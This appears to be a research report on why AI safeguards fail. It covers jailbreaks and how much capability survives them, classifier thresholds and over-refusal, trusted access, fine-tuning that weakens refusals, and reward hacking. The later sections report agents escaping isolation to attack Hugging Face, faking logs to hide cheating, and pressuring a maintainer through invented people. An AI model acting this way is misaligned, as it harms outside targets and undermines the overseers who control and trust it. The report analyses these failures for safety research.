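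Software security has long used such scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and many organizations used it to decide what to repair first. According to Resilient Cyber, research published by the ACM, a computing society, found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the affected system can reach. The jailbreak scales have similar gaps. They estimate how easily someone could use a technique, but don't measure whether people are using it. The four axes also don't distinguish a customer-service chatbot from an agent that controls a company's servers, although the same jailbreak could do far more damage through the agent.

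### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Capability gain also depends on how well the model works after a jailbreak. A jailbreak may be less dangerous than it looks if it makes the model's answers unreliable, a loss researchers call a jailbreak tax. The two attacks that made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate on science questions gave some support to this possibility.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounties and expert red-teamers, and five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences. The questions were harmless, so the researchers could compare each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

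relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Each jailbreak's score is the best result from ten ways of asking the question, since an attacker would try to get the best answers possible. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% with no limit on how long it could think.

Haiku lost an average of 20.4 percentage points of accuracy, and Opus lost 7.1. Together with the relative losses, these figures imply that Haiku fell from roughly 62% to 41% and Opus from 92% to 85%. The jailbroken Opus was therefore much more accurate than Haiku without a jailbreak, and it also beat Sonnet 4.5's normal accuracy on all five sets of questions. An attacker cares about how much ability remains after the jailbreak, and a better model retains more because it starts higher and loses less.

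The reason seems to be that many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weak model uses up its ability working out the question, while a stronger model can understand it and go on to answer it. If this is right, the tax will keep falling as models improve, even if attackers change nothing.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the average no longer defeat Anthropic's classifiers. Of those that still do, some of the more elaborate ones evaded the classifier on 52% to 92% of harmful test prompts but reduced the model's ability by about a third. UK AISI's automated attack was much more serious, since it evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. These evasion rates are rough because the test used only 25 harmful prompts.

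Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder work. Across all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average. However, the jailbreak that OpenAI found in its large automated search barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's results on agentic hacking tasks.

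Small losses at each step add up over a long project, but retrying failed steps can more than make up for them. In the earlier example, a novice with full help completes each step 95% of the time and has about an 8% chance of finishing 50 steps. If a jailbreak cuts the success rate at each step by 7.7%, to about 87.7%, his chance of finishing falls to about 0.14%. If he can also tell when a step has failed and try it once more, he completes each step about 98.5% of the time and has about a 47% chance of finishing all 50. The tax therefore protects best where failures are hard to notice or steps are expensive to repeat, which may be true in a laboratory.

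Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. They all work at Anthropic and tested only Claude models on harmless questions, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models or to questions about weapons. The recommendation doesn't depend on those percentages, because one working jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact is enough to defeat a safety argument based on impairment, and the researchers found one.

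### The espionage campaign of 2025

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic did report intrusions in the campaign it disclosed in November 2025, saying that Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into a small number of their roughly 30 targets. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

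The hackers had passed the work off as legitimate security testing. As with Amazon's request, the safeguards were limited because the model has little way of checking who is asking. Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work, which slowed the hackers somewhat because they could not trust its results without checking them.

A single answer from this campaign might not have looked very serious, because a skilled hacker could have done many of the steps with existing tools. The attackers gained by having software do so many of them quickly and with little human labour. Anthropic's draft scale can account for this, since a technique that greatly speeds up experts scores highly for capability gain, but assessors would have to look at the whole operation. The public argument about Fable 5 concerned a handful of outputs, which are a poor basis for judging what a jailbreak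 could contribute to a long attack.

The campaign is good evidence for the second claim of the adversarial premise, because attackers with a serious purpose found a way past a leading model's safeguards and thought it worth using. However, nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, and we can't tell from this case alone how often this happens.

### What field records miss

Counting known cases doesn't give a misuse rate either, because a case enters the record only if somebody detects it:

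recorded cases = successful misuses × chance of detection

Suppose attackers succeed 100 times in a year and the developer detects 10% of the cases, so it records 10. The next year, better safeguards cut the successes to 40 and better monitoring catches half of them, so the developer records 20. The number of recorded cases has doubled even though misuse has fallen by 60%. A company that monitors its users carefully and publishes what it finds can easily look worse than one that does neither.

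A lack of recorded misuse is also weak evidence of safety. If each successful misuse had a 10% chance of being detected, 30 of them would produce three recorded cases on average, but there would still be about a 4% chance of recording none. Misuse of open models is even harder to count because developers have no logs of what people do with copies on their own computers.

The record also leaves out much of what safeguards achieve. It doesn't show a prevented attack when someone expects a ban and never tries, gives up after two refusals, or goes straight to a model that is easier to break. If a well-defended model has no recorded misuse, we can't tell from that alone whether its safeguards deterred people, its monitoring missed them, or they found what they needed elsewhere.

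Some kinds of misuse are also easier to detect than others. A hacking campaign against 30 organizations takes many requests and leaves traces on the victims' networks as well as in the developer's logs. Someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen may leave only a single conversation, and there may be no victim to report it until much later. Known cases will therefore tend to be long cyber-attacks, even if other kinds of misuse are just as common.

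## Harmless requests refused as the price of robustness

A developer could prevent all misuse of its model by having it refuse every request, but nobody would pay for that model, so every developer refuses less. Jailbreaks may persist because developers, who know how to block far more attacks than they do, stop where blocking more would drive away too many honest users. If so, the remaining jailbreaks would reflect a choice about helpfulness rather than an inability to defend the model.

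This would explain why UK AISI needed hours to get help with biology and only minutes in less protected areas. It also implies that jailbreaks should run out as a developer refuses more, which we can check.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks exchanges that score above a threshold. Suppose that the scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of attacks follow the same curve with an average of d. If the threshold is t, then

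harmless requests refused = 1 − Φ(t)

attacks missed = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and let through 4.4% of attacks, which fits a d of about 4.4. Changing only the threshold would then give these results:

| Harmless requests refused | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 13.9% |
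| 0.38% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.3% |

Real scores won't follow such neat curves, but the pattern is realistic. A developer willing to refuse 5% of harmless requests could deliberately set the threshold low as a safety margin and cut the misses to about a fourteenth.

### Evidence that developers choose

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the 2025 classifiers in much this way. They first limited how many harmless requests the system could refuse, for example by allowing it to add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Looser limits would have let them catch at least as many attacks. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the 2024 prototype, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

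Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users. It went furthest in biology, where it blocked almost every query. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. The number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 will now explain a patient's lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

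OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI admits that this creates friction for harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and at first users could not see when this safeguard was triggered. Open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected, and the company decided to make it visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Hidden safeguards make over-refusal hard to measure, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

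These cases show that developers can move the threshold a long way in either direction, and do so for commercial as well as safety reasons.

### The price of stopping an attack

Suppose a chatbot has ten million harmless conversations and faces 100 attempted attacks. Raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points would add 38,000 refusals. If the system stops 95.6% of the attacks, it refuses about 400 extra harmless requests for each attack it stops. This is only an illustration, because the number of attacks is invented and the two percentages come from different tests, one on real conversations and the other on artificial attacks.

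The 0.38 figure is also rough, because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. The model's own refusal training would also have stopped about 14 of the 100 attacks without the classifiers. Counting only the other 82 or so that the classifiers stopped, the ratio rises to about 470 extra refusals per attack stopped.

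How many harmless requests are worth refusing to stop an attack depends on the harm the attack would do. If each refusal costs a user the equivalent of a dollar in annoyance, stopping an attack costs $400 to $500. That would be far too much to prevent an insulting poem but well worth paying to prevent a biological weapon, so it makes sense for developers to accept many more refusals in biology than in most other areas.

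However, the calculation counts attempts, and one person may make many of them. If a single attacker made all 100, the developer would have refused 38,000 harmless requests, and the attacker would probably still have got his answer unless a ban had stopped him first.

Refusals are also unevenly distributed, which an average doesn't show. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 switches to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The safeguards must have stopped roughly 40% of these questions.

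That score exaggerates the harm to an ordinary user, who would usually get an answer from the weaker model. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks and lowered the overall pass rate by less than a percentage point. Most users would hardly notice such a loss, but a toxicologist would, because the safeguards might divert nearly every serious question they asked.

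### Better methods

A developer can ease the trade-off between safety and helpfulness by improving the classifier, which in the bell-curve model means increasing d. Raising d from 4.4 to 5.0 would let the developer refuse only 0.05% of harmless requests and still miss no more than 4.4% of attacks.

When Sharma and colleagues applied their later methods to the weapons rules from Anthropic's prototype classifiers, the refusal rate fell from about 44% to 1.74%. Fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded too, although their writers had not been trying to beat the new system. The researchers had greatly expanded the list of allowed topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. In separate experiments that held the false-alarm rate fixed, more training data also helped catch more attacks.

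Cunningham and colleagues compared the older pair of classifiers with the newer exchange classifier after setting each system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A higher refusal rate therefore can't explain why testers found high-risk flaws less often in the newer design. The final version refused 0.05% of harmless queries in production. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, although the rules and the traffic had also changed.

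OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests across many subjects, meaning that it handles harmful requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI's biology results, measured on the models without their outer filters, are more mixed. The table shows percentages, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | Safe answers to severe requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not over-refused |
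|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8 | 97.0 | 97.8 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI made the model safer but doubled its over-refusals, from about 15% to 30%. The next two models removed nearly all of these over-refusals and were only a little less safe. Over-refusals fell much more than safety did, although the overall pattern looks like movement back and forth along a fixed trade-off. Astra then cut unsafe answers to severe requests from 5.7% to 0.2%, while over-refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra is therefore not a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in biology, and OpenAI acknowledges a slight regression. But it beats each of the three models before Sol on all three measures, so both safety and over-refusals have improved over the longer period.

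SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, found a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests when it tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI had thus halved the share of harmful requests that got through and made refusals of harmless ones almost five times as common. If harmless biology requests outnumber harmful ones by 1,000 to one, Astra refuses about 220 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it refuses.

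Better methods have clearly eased the trade-off between robustness and answering harmless requests, but not removed it, and developers still have to decide how to use each improvement. OpenAI seems to have used some of Astra's improvement to make its biology safeguards stricter, whereas Anthropic used the improvements in its August update to let its models answer more questions.

### Whether jailbreaks run out

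No published test shows a useful general model free of jailbreaks at any refusal rate. The 2024 prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was barely useful, yet bounty participants still extracted some prohibited information. Four of their reports succeeded on the hardest of the ten questions, and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. The extra refusals may still have provided real protection.

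GPT-5.6 Sol is a more serious problem for the argument that jailbreaks persist because developers want to avoid refusing harmless requests. OpenAI had made the cyber safeguards much stricter and accepted the complaints, yet UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Reluctance to annoy customers could explain a few gaps at the edge of a developer's policy, but hardly techniques that worked across the kinds of cyber-attack it was trying hardest to prevent.

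The bell-curve model suggests why refusing more harmless requests has limited effect. Its d describes a particular collection of attacks, and an attacker can search for prompts that look more innocent. If he lowers the average score of his prompts from 4.4 to 2, the classifier that refuses 0.38% of harmless requests would miss about 75% of his attacks. If the developer made it refuse 5% of harmless requests, it would still miss about 36%. To reduce that to about 3%, it would have to refuse 44% of harmless requests.

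In the worst case, the attacker's prompts get the same scores as harmless ones, so a developer who stops 95.6% of the attacks must also refuse 95.6% of harmless requests. Ball and colleagues proved that a fast input filter can face this situation, though only with a model built for the purpose. Still, an attacker whose search keeps succeeding moves toward this case, and lowering the threshold does not make the harmful prompts easier to distinguish from harmless ones.

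Fable 5 supports the argument best. It blocked requests very broadly, and neither its bounty nor FAR.AI's tests found a universal jailbreak. But FAR.AI ran its tests in July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally detects harmful and dual-use biology, but it gives no figures for jailbreaks. Repeating the same attacks on both versions, along with adaptive ones, would show how much the extra refusals had added to robustness. Anthropic wrote in June that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in keeping expectations low, although either would surely have advertised a model that nobody could jailbreak.

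### Requests that look the same

Even a perfect reader could not tell from the text alone whether some requests are harmful. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A request for help with either kind of work could come from a medical researcher or from an attacker posing as one.

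Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published with examples:

- Prohibited uses help attackers much more than defenders. They include ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, and writing code that exploits a flaw.
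- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow these, but the safety margin blocks a large fraction of them.
- Benign uses include debugging and analysing logs.

A classifier can usually distinguish ransomware from debugging. The second category is harder because an honest tester and a criminal may need identical code. According to Anthropic, the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether the system's owner has authorized it. The prompt may not include either fact, and a criminal can lie about both. Fable 5 is therefore meant to block the entire category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

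In these cases, a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot avoid the trade-off. If the developer allows the request, an attacker gets help without needing a jailbreak, but blocking it also denies help to every honest tester. More computation or better training would not change this, because the missing information isn't in the text. Monitoring a user's other conversations may supply some of it, unless the attacker spreads the work across accounts.

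### Trusted access

Developers can get some of the missing information by checking who the user is. The reasoning follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that a request is malicious = (odds for this kind of user) × (how much likelier a malicious user is to write it)

If honest and malicious users write identical requests, the second factor is 1 and the developer can't use the text to tell the users apart. Only the first factor can help, and verification changes it.

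Suppose that a model receives a million requests for help with penetration testing and that 1,000 come from criminals. If the model refuses them all, it refuses 999 harmless requests for each criminal one. If the developer instead verifies users, with a check that passes 90% of the honest requests and 1% of the criminal ones, the model refuses 99,900 honest requests and 990 criminal ones. That is about 101 harmless refusals for each criminal request stopped, roughly a tenth as many as before, though ten criminal requests now get through. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how hard it is to fool the check.

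OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers of Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the outer cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol for approved users, but the model keeps its refusal training. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

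Blue makes a bigger difference for less extreme requests. OpenAI reports that, when asked to write code demonstrating that a vulnerability is real, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Blue. For authorized tests that imitate an attacker, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These gaps are the clearest evidence that the developer chose to withhold much of what ordinary users can't get. They also show how much useful work the ordinary safeguards block, since defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first.

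Trusted access lets a developer be stricter with the public because honest specialists can get access another way. Anthropic has a similar scheme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Conversely, OpenAI also has a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, under which Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow.

This approach puts students and independent researchers at a disadvantage, because they can't prove who they are as easily as a hospital's security team can. It also means that a criminal who steals a trusted account doesn't need a jailbreak, because the developer has already removed the safeguards a jailbreak would have to defeat. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and, from September 2026, requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. These measures help, but an attacker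 can look for flaws in the identity checks instead of the model. Companies have more experience defending accounts than language models, so this is probably a good trade, provided that the trusted group stays small enough to monitor.

### How much of the failure is a choice

The trade-off between robustness and answering harmless requests explains most of the safeguard gaps in ordinary dual-use work, where developers knowingly allow requests that some criminals will also make. It also explains why safeguards are much weaker in some areas than in others.

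It explains much less of what UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI was trying to block the help that the testers obtained. Refusing even more requests might have made the universal jailbreaks take longer to find, but nothing in the published record suggests that it would have eliminated them while leaving a model people wanted to use.

The argument is therefore a better defence of the developers' competence than of their safeguards. A gap is equally useful to an attacker whether the developer left it open to please customers or didn't know how to close it. The difference matters more in an emergency. A developer can quickly close a gap it chose to leave open by lowering the refusal threshold and accepting the complaints, but if it didn't know how to close the gap, it first has to find the flaw and then work out how to detect it.

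## Safeguard failures that arise from training and from models pursuing tasks

In every jailbreak described so far, somebody wanted help that the safeguards were meant to prevent, even when software was used to search for the jailbreak. Safeguards also fail when nobody is attacking them. Harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, training can reward misbehaviour that a monitor misses, and a model can cross a limit that keeps it from finishing its task.

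The third claim of the adversarial premise is that a model's own optimization would find flaws as human attackers do. A failure supports this claim best if a safeguard was working and something searched for a way past it. It supports the claim much less if the model found a gap by chance or if someone had switched off the safeguard.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Businesses often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this damages refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, going through each collection once. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the percentage of answers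 rated 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Adding examples of refusals to the training data only partly restored the safeguards. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 19.7% with 500 refusal examples and 22.1% with 1,000, the latter still about four times the original rate. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their refusal training, or that training them to be helpful conflicted with refusing, the kind of conflict Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

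Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a larger effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared open models before and after the models were trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and programming. Given 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, but it was the same for both groups.

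In many of these cases, the model's reasoning included an excuse for helping that the user had not given. One model, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

Simple forgetting doesn't explain the harmful answers well, because the models still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked to classify them. To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers took 102 cases from one model and had it rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences had shifted the model's activations toward compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. But excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else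 must explain the rest.

The model sometimes reasons through several excuses before it complies, which looks like a search for a way past the refusal, but nothing in its training had rewarded searching for one. The researchers looked for the most common excuses in one model's training data and found none. The damage was also easy to repair. When they retrained that model with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to about 1,000 science and puzzle examples, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. Its reasoning still contained excuses in about 37% of the safe answers, but it no longer acted on them.

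Suppose the publisher trains its chatbot on logic puzzles so that it can discuss clues more intelligently, and the chatbot then names the murderer to anyone who asks. This can happen without anyone searching for a flaw, because nothing in the new training tested whether the chatbot would still refuse. Such a result is good evidence that a developer must retest refusals after every round of training, but weak evidence that optimization searches for gaps. The evidence also comes from plain requests to fairly small or old models, and a developer that ends each round with fresh refusal training may never see the effect.

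### Training that rewards what a monitor misses

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. The reward comes from a grader, often another model, so behaviour that the grader mistakenly scores highly also becomes more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose a monitor catches one kind of cheating 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, and a model starts out doing both equally often. The monitor catches half of all cheating at first. If training then reinforces each kind in proportion to how often it gets through, the hard-to-catch kind will be nine times as common as the other after one round, and the monitor will catch only 18% of all cheating. After a second round it will catch 11%. The monitor's detection rate for each kind hasn't changed, but a developer who counted its alarms would think the model had become more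 honest.

In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalizing a model when its written reasoning included a plan to cheat could teach it to cheat without mentioning the plan.

OpenAI found more evidence of selection after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes reviewing the reasoning from earlier training and finding that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Most of it was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites. In a more serious case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, so training reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorized probing of computer systems also increased during one of the runs.

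Some agents tried to alter their work records so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating. They described this openly in their reasoning, which therefore did not show the concealment that OpenAI reported in 2025. However, a review of written reasoning would miss any cheating that the reasoning does not reveal.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. But three outside investigators, two from METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do) and one from Redwood Research, found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These entries were obvious, small-scale tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's statement may concern different records,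 since it appears in a discussion of training.

OpenAI's review shows that cheating increased as training went on, but it can't isolate the effect of the rewards. An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to doing so. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarizes reporting by Fortune, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment.

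The same article describes an analysis of the July test's scoring by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If q is the chance of solving the task honestly and d is the chance that the grader catches a cheat, cheating gives the better expected score whenever

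1 − d > q

On an impossible task, q is 0, so cheating has a higher expected score than honest work unless the grader catches it every time. If success is worth one point, a developer would have to deduct at least (1 − d)/d points for each detected cheat to remove that incentive, which is 0.11 points at a 90% detection rate and one point at 50%. The deduction would also favour the kinds of cheating the grader detects least.

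Scores in a test don't train the model, so this incentive matters only if earlier training had taught the agents to pursue high scores. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, suspects that it had, because a grader that misses cheating rewards it. His explanation fits another case reported in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, in which an OpenAI model got around a block on a government website and took data on hospital beds. The model grading its work marked some answers correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the unauthorized access.

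In these cases, training does search for flaws, because it tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well. If one agent finds a loophole by chance, training can turn that into a habit of looking for loopholes. This supports the third claim of the adversarial premise as it applies to graders and monitors. It provides little evidence about whether training would also find ways past refusals, because ordinary tasks don't reward a model for answering a forbidden request.

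### The Hugging Face attack and the UK test

The July attack grew out of ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

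Later that month, UK AISI asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

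| Condition | OpenAI's test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, apart from controlled access to software packages | Allowed |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Instructions | Use only the specified flaw | No specific ban on acting over the internet or deceiving people |
| Task difficulty | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
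| Monitoring | General security alerts | General security alerts |

OpenAI had also left out the system prompts and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products, but the isolation was a working safeguard. Agents got past it by finding previously unknown software flaws while looking for ways to cheat. This is the clearest case in the public record of models searching for a way past a safeguard without being asked to. The agents had clear instructions about what was allowed, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

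People also contributed to the failure. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they took a compromised system offline, and the tests resumed two days later.

The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of this difference may arise because agents spend longer on tasks they can't solve. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. In the British test, one agent behaved this way in some runs even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

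The two reports differ on why the agents carried out the attack. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In both explanations, the agents were pursuing a score. The outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the material. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

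OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that the instructions and software it uses in Codex, its coding product, cut agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, fewer than seven would have remained, though one agent was enough to start the message board. A reduction this large would mean that the agents were not determined to escape no matter what. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess how well the safeguards work.

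In the British test, the agents did not need to escape because UK AISI had given them internet access. The classifiers were off, so the main remaining safeguard was the model's own training to stay within its task. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such actions, there would be only about a 2% chance that Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs in which they occurred. But the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

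### Warnings before and after an attack begins

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the British incident on 23 October. Anthropic restarted models from a point in the transcript just before the attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The earlier part of the transcript had already brought the model close to attacking, so the 83% doesn't measure how likely such an attack is to arise from scratch.

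Anthropic then added a warning to the model's notes that its actions could harm real people. When the warning came before the attack, Mythos 5 started the attack in only 13% of replays. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to only 5%. Anthropic calls this effect momentum, because the model's notes on its progress made the plan look already approved. A safeguard that depends on the model noticing harm may therefore work fairly well at the start of a task and hardly at all later.

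UK AISI's findings are less favourable. Its researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the targets were real people outside the test, but the model often acknowledged the risk and carried on. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated. The institute had earlier said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in use, as Alexander feared in 2022.

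### Open sandboxes and refusal training

Critics of the industry argue that many of these incidents result from companies' own security lapses (Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) mentions this view). To the extent that they are right, the incidents tell us little about refusal training. Bayes' rule shows why:

new odds that refusals are weak = old odds × (chance of the incident if refusals are weak) / (chance if they are strong)

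In both tests, the evaluators asked for a simulated cyber-attack and wanted the model to comply. Whether an agent then uses a connection that somebody left open depends very little on how well it refuses a criminal's request. If the chance of an incident were 10% with weak refusals and 8% with strong ones, and we began with even odds, an incident would raise the probability that refusals are weak only to about 56%. By contrast, if a model with weak refusals would write ransomware for a stranger who plainly asks for it half the time, and one with strong refusals 1% of the time, a single success would raise the probability from the same even odds to 98%.

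The publisher might ask its chatbot to collect reviews of the novel and forget to lock the folder containing the last chapter. If the chatbot opens the folder, the publisher learns that its access controls failed and that the chatbot doesn't keep out of unlocked folders, but not whether the chatbot would tell a reader who the murderer is.

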